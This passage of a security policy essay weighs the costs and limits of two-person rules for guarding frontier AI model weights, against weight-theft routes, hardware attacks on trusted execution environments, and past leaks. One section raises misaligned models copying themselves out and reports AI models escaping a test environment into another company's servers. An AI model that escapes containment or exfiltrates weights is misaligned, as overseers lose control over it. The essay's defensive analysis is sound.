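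Slower repairs mean the site needs more spare servers. The average number of servers out of service equals the number of faults per day times the repair time in days. With 47 faults a day, an extra hour per repair keeps about two more servers out of service. At Prometheus's cost per unit of computing power, two spare eight-GPU servers would cost about $530,000, or $106,000 a year over five years.

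Stopping work after a suspected breach could cost much more. FAI points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. Suppose the door system shows that someone was alone with the servers for 20 minutes, and the company halts a 100,000-GPU job for a day to investigate. The halt would cost about $1.8 million, which is more than a year of the second person's wages in three of the four estimates above, so a manager would be under pressure to find an innocent explanation for the alarm.

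### Finding enough people

Under a two-person rule, one absence can stop all work in the room. Suppose a site schedules two technicians for each of three daily shifts, and each has a 3 percent chance of being unexpectedly absent. At least one will be missing on

(1 − 0.97²) × 1,095 ≈ 65 shifts a year.

If the site schedules three technicians per shift, fewer than two will show up on only about three shifts a year. The third technician adds another post to staff, which costs roughly $500,000.

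The United States had about 146,000 network support specialists in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so hiring 10 or even 50 more would hardly affect the national supply. It is harder to find people who live near a particular site, know its hardware, will work nights and can pass the vetting. Sites that split long watches to keep people attentive need even more staff.

Because the draft SL5 standard requires top-level vetting for both partners, a company would have to vet its existing technicians as well as the new ones, and some might not pass. Suppose a site needs 100 qualified people, a quarter of candidates qualify, and a fifth of the staff leave each year. The company would have to screen 400 candidates at the start and 80 a year after that. It could not do this quickly, and Thiergart and colleagues list building organizational capability among the tasks companies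 need to plan years ahead.

### Vendors and construction crews

Some repairs need a specialist from the manufacturer. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware failures, IBM reported that 2 to 5 percent of its AI hardware failed each month and that many failures required vendor repair. If that rate applies to whole servers, a site with 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 failures a month.

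If vendors handled half the failures and each visit took four hours, the two escorts that the draft standard requires would together spend 12,000 to 30,000 hours a year on these visits. That is the work of 7 to 17 employees and would cost $0.7 million to $1.7 million a year.

Construction could need even more escorts, because companies start using AI data centers before they finish building them. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus already supplies 471 megawatts to its computing equipment and projects 1,022 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Suppose 100 electricians work in a protected area for ten hours a day, 250 days a year, with a pair of escorts for every ten electricians. The escorts would work 50,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 28 employees, who would cost $2.9 million a year in total. Each pair would also find it hard to watch ten people at once.

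It would be cheaper to wall off the unfinished area, give the builders their own entrance and bring in the weights only after the builders leave. This is harder at a site like Prometheus, which is partly in weatherproof tents, because a Red Zone needs a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling.

### Making fewer visits

Operators can save up repairs and do them together. If every fault needed a visit, a site with 47 faults a day could replace 47 separate entries with one daily round. Partners would spend less time waiting for calls, though the hours of repair work would not fall.

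However, broken servers would pile up between rounds. Just before a daily round, 47 would be waiting, and spares to replace their capacity would cost about $2.5 million a year. Just before a weekly round, about 330 would be waiting, or 2.7 percent of the site, and the spares would cost $17.6 million a year. Either option costs more than the $1 million for a second person at every repair, so the better reason to batch repairs is that fewer entries improve security.

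Some sites may already have enough spares. The cluster in the Lablup report kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, almost 5 percent. The report also found that three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a training session. Some of those exclusions were precautionary, but retiring the servers left out most often could avoid many repeat visits.

A more extreme option is never to repair anything. Microsoft's Project Natick ran servers in a sealed underwater capsule for two years. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), fewer than 1 percent failed, about one-eighth the rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping into equipment and pulling cables, so keeping people out may prevent some faults. But if AI servers failed at the rates IBM reported, a sealed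 room would lose 22 to 46 percent of them in a year.

Robots could do some of the maintenance that now requires people to visit. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. Some are wheeled robots with arms at Prometheus, according to Techstrong.it, but Meta has found that robots are not yet suited to the extensive cabling in some of Nvidia's newest systems. Microsoft is developing robots that clean and install optical fibers, with the goal of data centers that maintain themselves. Google has tested robots for managing hard drives, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. Automating drive handling may help security the most, since it would keep people away from drives that might hold weights.

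A robot also creates a new risk, because a hacker who controls it can physically handle equipment in the server room. The draft SL5 standard bans wireless devices from Red Zones, so a wheeled robot would need a cable or enough autonomy to work without a connection. People would also have to enter in pairs to repair the robot.

### Money or people

Two-person access is cheap compared with the data center it protects. Prometheus's capital cost is about $3.6 billion a year when spread over five years, excluding electricity. Suppose the site needed as many repairs as 536,000 separate H100s, which is probably too many because each newer chip does the work of several H100s. At the scaled-up Llama 3 rate, a second person at every repair would cost $5.3 million a year, or 0.15 percent of the annual capital cost. The high estimate would be $28 million, or 0.8 percent. Vendor escorts, night premiums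 and spare servers would add to this, but the site's owner could still afford it.

Staffing is a tighter constraint than hardware, because a company can buy spare servers in advance but can't quickly find a second vetted technician at three in the morning. If a site adopts the rule before it has enough qualified staff, repairs will fall behind and supervisors will be tempted to let someone go in alone. The company should start recruiting and vetting well before the rule takes effect, and keep enough spare servers that broken machines can wait until a pair is available.

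## Would a two-person rule stop the theft of frontier weights?

Even a fully staffed two-person rule protects weights only from thefts that involve the room it covers. The table rates the rule's effect on seven routes to the weights. It rates a second person in the room separately from dual authorization, because a company can adopt either one alone. The ratings are judgments that no public experiment has tested.

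| Route | Second person in the room | Second approval | What would help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | No effect | Some, unless the intruder controls the approval software | Isolated networks and outbound bandwidth limits |
| Misuse of a legitimate account | No effect on someone at a desk | Large for full copies, small for daily work | Limits on what each account can run |
| Stolen drive | Large | Small | Encryption, with the keys elsewhere |
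| Tampering with a running server | Large if the partner knows the hardware | Small | Erasing the weights before anyone opens the server |
| Implant placed during maintenance | Moderate | Small | Inspection by a different pair |
| Order from the operator's management | Small if both people work for the operator | Large if the AI company must approve and hardware enforces it | An observer from outside the operator |
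| State that compels staff | Very small | Some if an approver is beyond its reach | Keeping the weights out of that country |

### Thefts from a distance

A two-person rule in the server room does not stop someone who breaks in over the network. Dual authorization could still hinder the intruder by requiring two approvals for a full copy of the weights, but an intruder who controls the approval software can enter both. The control is stronger if each approver has to press a button on a separate device that nobody can operate remotely.

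An employee who misuses a legitimate account can also steal weights from a desk. Requiring a second person's approval is a serious obstacle if their job seldom involves copying a whole model. It is much less effective against a researcher who uses the weights every day, because nobody could review each command. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside the Weight Enclaves and require staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. A dishonest researcher would then have to get malicious code past those checks.

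The thief might also be an AI model. The draft standard treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider, although this version has no measures specific to this threat. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report does not describe a theft of OpenAI's weights, but it shows that models can already get into another company's servers without anyone physically accessing the hardware.

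AI is also likely to make skilled hacking cheaper. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. These networks may be easier to attack than real ones, for example because nobody is defending them, so a model that succeeds in a test might not be able to steal weights from a well-defended AI company. Even so, cheaper hacking would let many more attackers make a serious attempt, and none of them would need to visit the data center.

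### Alone with an open server

Recent research makes the server room look more dangerous. Some processors offer a protected environment that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to a remote computer which software is running, a process called attestation. In principle, this would let a cloud provider's staff run a customer's model without being able to read its weights.

In October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on such environments. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. With access to a server's memory hardware and equipment that cost about $50 to $1,000, the researchers defeated protections in Intel and AMD processors. Neither company promises that these protections will withstand physical attacks.

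The problem can extend to AI accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. If an attacker defeats the main processor's protection, the accelerator's protection may fail too.

The researchers showed that the tools for defeating this kind of protection can be inexpensive and small enough to carry, though none of them stole a frontier model. Their work is probably the best technical argument for a second person in the room, because the attacker has to open a server and handle its memory. A partner who knows what the inside should look like has a fair chance of noticing an extra part.

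WireTap and TEE.fail also point to a weakness that a two-person rule could not address. The researchers extracted the secret keys that processors use for attestation. An attacker could do this at home on a purchased machine, then pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one. A company that sends weights to any machine with a valid attestation could send them to the thief. It can reduce this risk by accepting only machines in its own inventory.

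### Before and after the visit

A technician could install an implant in a few minutes, and the data might leave weeks later, so the partner's only chance to notice the implant is during the visit. The company has another chance to find it if a different pair inspects the server afterwards and compares it with photographs from before the repair.

An attacker could also tamper with the equipment before it arrives. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* (2026) describes criminal networks that used hacked freight accounts, fake identities and false GPS signals to steal shipments. New servers normally hold no weights, and the thieves probably wanted to resell the equipment. But a spy who diverted a truck the same way could alter the servers and deliver them late. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install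 a back door that bypasses all other security mechanisms, and two technicians in a server room would have no way to see it.

The theft of a drive is the easiest kind for a partner to notice, but it is also where a partner adds the least protection if the drive is encrypted and its key is stored elsewhere.

### What thieves have done so far

The two best-known leaks of model weights both came from people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta announced the language model LLaMA and gave its weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to download them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model.

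Neither leak required anyone to enter a server room. Dual authorization would probably not have prevented them, because both companies had chosen to send the weights to outsiders. Mistral had watermarked the copy it sent, but a watermark can help trace a leak, not reverse it.

The best-documented prosecution of an AI company insider concerns technology for training models rather than weights. According to *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files on his work laptop and uploaded them to a personal account. The 2024 indictment alleged that he uploaded more than 500 files between May 2022 and May 2023 in a way that evaded Google's leak-detection software.

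A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

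The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for almost a year. A full set of weights would be harder to smuggle out this way than 500 documents, because terabytes of outgoing traffic are easier to notice. But the case suggests that an AI company may gain more from monitoring its employees' accounts than its server racks.

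Prosecutors alleged that in December 2023 another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, making it look as if he was at work when he was in China. Software that counts badges would have recorded him as present. A biometric check at the door would have prevented that.

A newer case did require someone to be on the premises. Federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A court ordered him held after prosecutors cited his resources and ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. He allegedly wanted to record conversations about OpenAI's technology, so a two-person rule limited to server rooms would have made no difference.

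Competitors can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that US law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models this way. The copy is usually imperfect, but a competitor can make it from another continent with only access to the model's answers.

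None of these cases involved a person alone with a server. That is evidence against making the server room a company's first priority, but weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights there. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files publicly, whereas a spy would keep them secret.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking a promise about its weights. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable its models are, Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against attempts by most attackers, including corporate espionage teams, to steal certain models' weights.

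Anthropic's Claude models run in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a senior executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights. The provider could alter its access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to another machine, and Anthropic would probably have no independent way to check. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could then extract the weights from a server "without too much difficulty".

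Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised protection it could not provide. He did not think using these data centers was especially reckless, and he guessed there was a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

Two people from Anthropic replied. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope, because an update in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives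 would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable.

Habryka objected that most readers would take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee. He estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky disputed that so many people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and later explained that by "insider" he had meant people with that authorization. Under this narrower meaning, the exclusion might not cover an executive who could reach the servers but had no permission to see the weights.

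Another commenter argued that being physically near a system does not give someone access to it. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

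A system may offer employees no way to log in and still be vulnerable to someone who attaches equipment to its circuits. The academic attacks published the month before support Habryka's general point, but the researchers did not attack Nitro, so their work does not show that anyone could take Claude's weights from an Amazon server.

Anthropic has since revised the policy, most recently on 26 May 2026, so the argument about the wording of version 2.2 may be out of date. Under version 3, Anthropic expects to publish a report on its risks every three to six months. Those reports would be a good place to explain who may be alone with Claude's weights in another company's building.

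### Two employees with one boss

A two-person rule run entirely by the cloud provider would do little against the theft Habryka described. An executive could choose both employees, tell them the customer had approved the work, and have someone alter the log afterwards. In the earlier formula for collusion, the correlation between the partners would be close to 1.

The second employee would still add a possible whistleblower. If each person who receives an improper order has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

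1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19 percent, with two people.

With five people it would be 41 percent. An executive who could lose a career and perhaps go to prison might find even 19 percent too high. But employees can report an order only if they recognize it as improper, and a request to move a customer's server sounds like ordinary work. The provider could give them a simple test, such as a rule that nobody opens these racks without a code directly from the AI company.

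To be independent, the second person must be someone the cloud provider's managers cannot command, such as an employee of the AI company or an outside auditor. That person would need to see the racks and have a separate way to report. Cloud providers may resist this, because a customer's employee could also see other customers' equipment. Putting the AI company's racks in their own cage would reduce the problem.

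Staffing would be a harder problem. Claude's weights are in many data centers, and Anthropic would need someone on call at each. A cheaper arrangement is an electronic lock that opens only with credentials from both companies, plus a sensor that reports to the AI company over its own connection. The provider controls the building and its power, so it could still break the lock, but the AI company would find out and could stop sending new models there.

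A government can defeat a two-person rule even when the two people work for different employers. It can order both to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone, or it can send its own agents into the building. An approver in another country could refuse to release an encryption key. IANA's crypto officers are similarly hard to coerce because they live far apart. A foreign approver would protect an encrypted archive but not a running server. The surest defense against a government the developer does not trust is to keep weights out of its territory, which is not an option when that government is the developer's own.

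### Other ways to protect the weights

Encryption in use works at all hours without extra staff, and it limits what a cloud provider's administrators can read. A two-person rule complements it because encryption's weakness is physical attack, where a second person is most useful. Better protection for accelerators will take time. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop and that AI companies must engage chipmakers during chip design.

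An outbound bandwidth limit has a different advantage, which is that it works even if nobody notices the theft. Its cost is that legitimate output has to fit through the same narrow connection. The earlier example allowed 63,000 bytes per second so that a 2-terabyte model would take a year to leave. At about four bytes per token, the unit in which language models produce text, that is

63,000 ÷ 4 = 15,750 tokens per second.

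If each answer appears at 50 tokens per second, the connection can serve about 315 conversations at once. That might be enough for a research team but is far too few for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a model much larger than the output it needs to send. To save bandwidth, they suggest measures such as removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. The margin is also smaller than it seems, because a thief willing to accept a 500-gigabyte compressed copy would need only three months.

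The limit does not stop someone inside the room from plugging in a drive. A person with a cable might also be able to bypass the hardware device that enforces it.

Tamper response means that a device detects an attempt to open or alter it and reacts, for example by erasing its data. The method suits weights unusually well because a server holds only a copy, and staff could reload 2 terabytes in about half an hour after a false alarm. A simple version needs no new chips. A switch could cut the power whenever someone opens a server, and the accelerators' memory would soon lose its contents. However, a skilled attacker might get around the switch, and a saboteur could trigger it repeatedly to keep the service offline.

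Limiting how often people enter a server room reduces every physical risk in the table, but it requires more spare servers. Each visit matters more, but the company can plan it, which makes two-person integrity easier to do well.

### Necessary protection or a distraction

The best case for the rule is that the other defenses depend on it. Someone has to install and repair every bandwidth limiter, tamper switch and hardware security module, and a technician working alone could sabotage any of them. A company can fix a software flaw at all its sites within days, but it cannot as quickly replace chips that reveal data to anyone with the right tools. Until better chips arrive, it can at least prevent people from being alone with the ones it has. It could start at its most sensitive site with qualified staff it already employs, for well under 1 percent of what the data center costs. Preventing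 even one theft would matter because nobody could reverse the loss.

Critics reasonably object that the known leaks of weights did not go through a server room, and that AI is likely to make attacks from outside easier. Vetted people who understand the hardware are scarce, and watching a cable replacement takes time they could spend investigating suspicious activity on the network. The rule also gives more people access to the room. Executives may like it because it is easy to explain to a board or a regulator, but the NSA's experience suggests that an organization can announce such a rule years before it works. The attackers with the most resources are also the most able to recruit, threaten or compel both partners.

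Which side is right depends largely on how well a company has protected its network. Suppose that, of 100 units of theft risk, 90 come from remote attacks and misused accounts and 10 from the server room. A two-person rule that removes four-fifths of the server-room risk then cuts the total by only 8 percent. If the company first cuts the remote and account risk by nine-tenths, to 9 units, the total is 19 units, and the same rule removes 8 of them, or 42 percent.

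These figures are invented, but the order they imply is reasonable. A company whose researchers can copy a whole model from their laptops should fix that before it requires technicians to work in pairs. Once a company has isolated its best model, the server room is one of the few ways left to reach it, and staff will probably also be moving more drives by hand. A company can begin vetting and training people for the rule while it is still working on the network.
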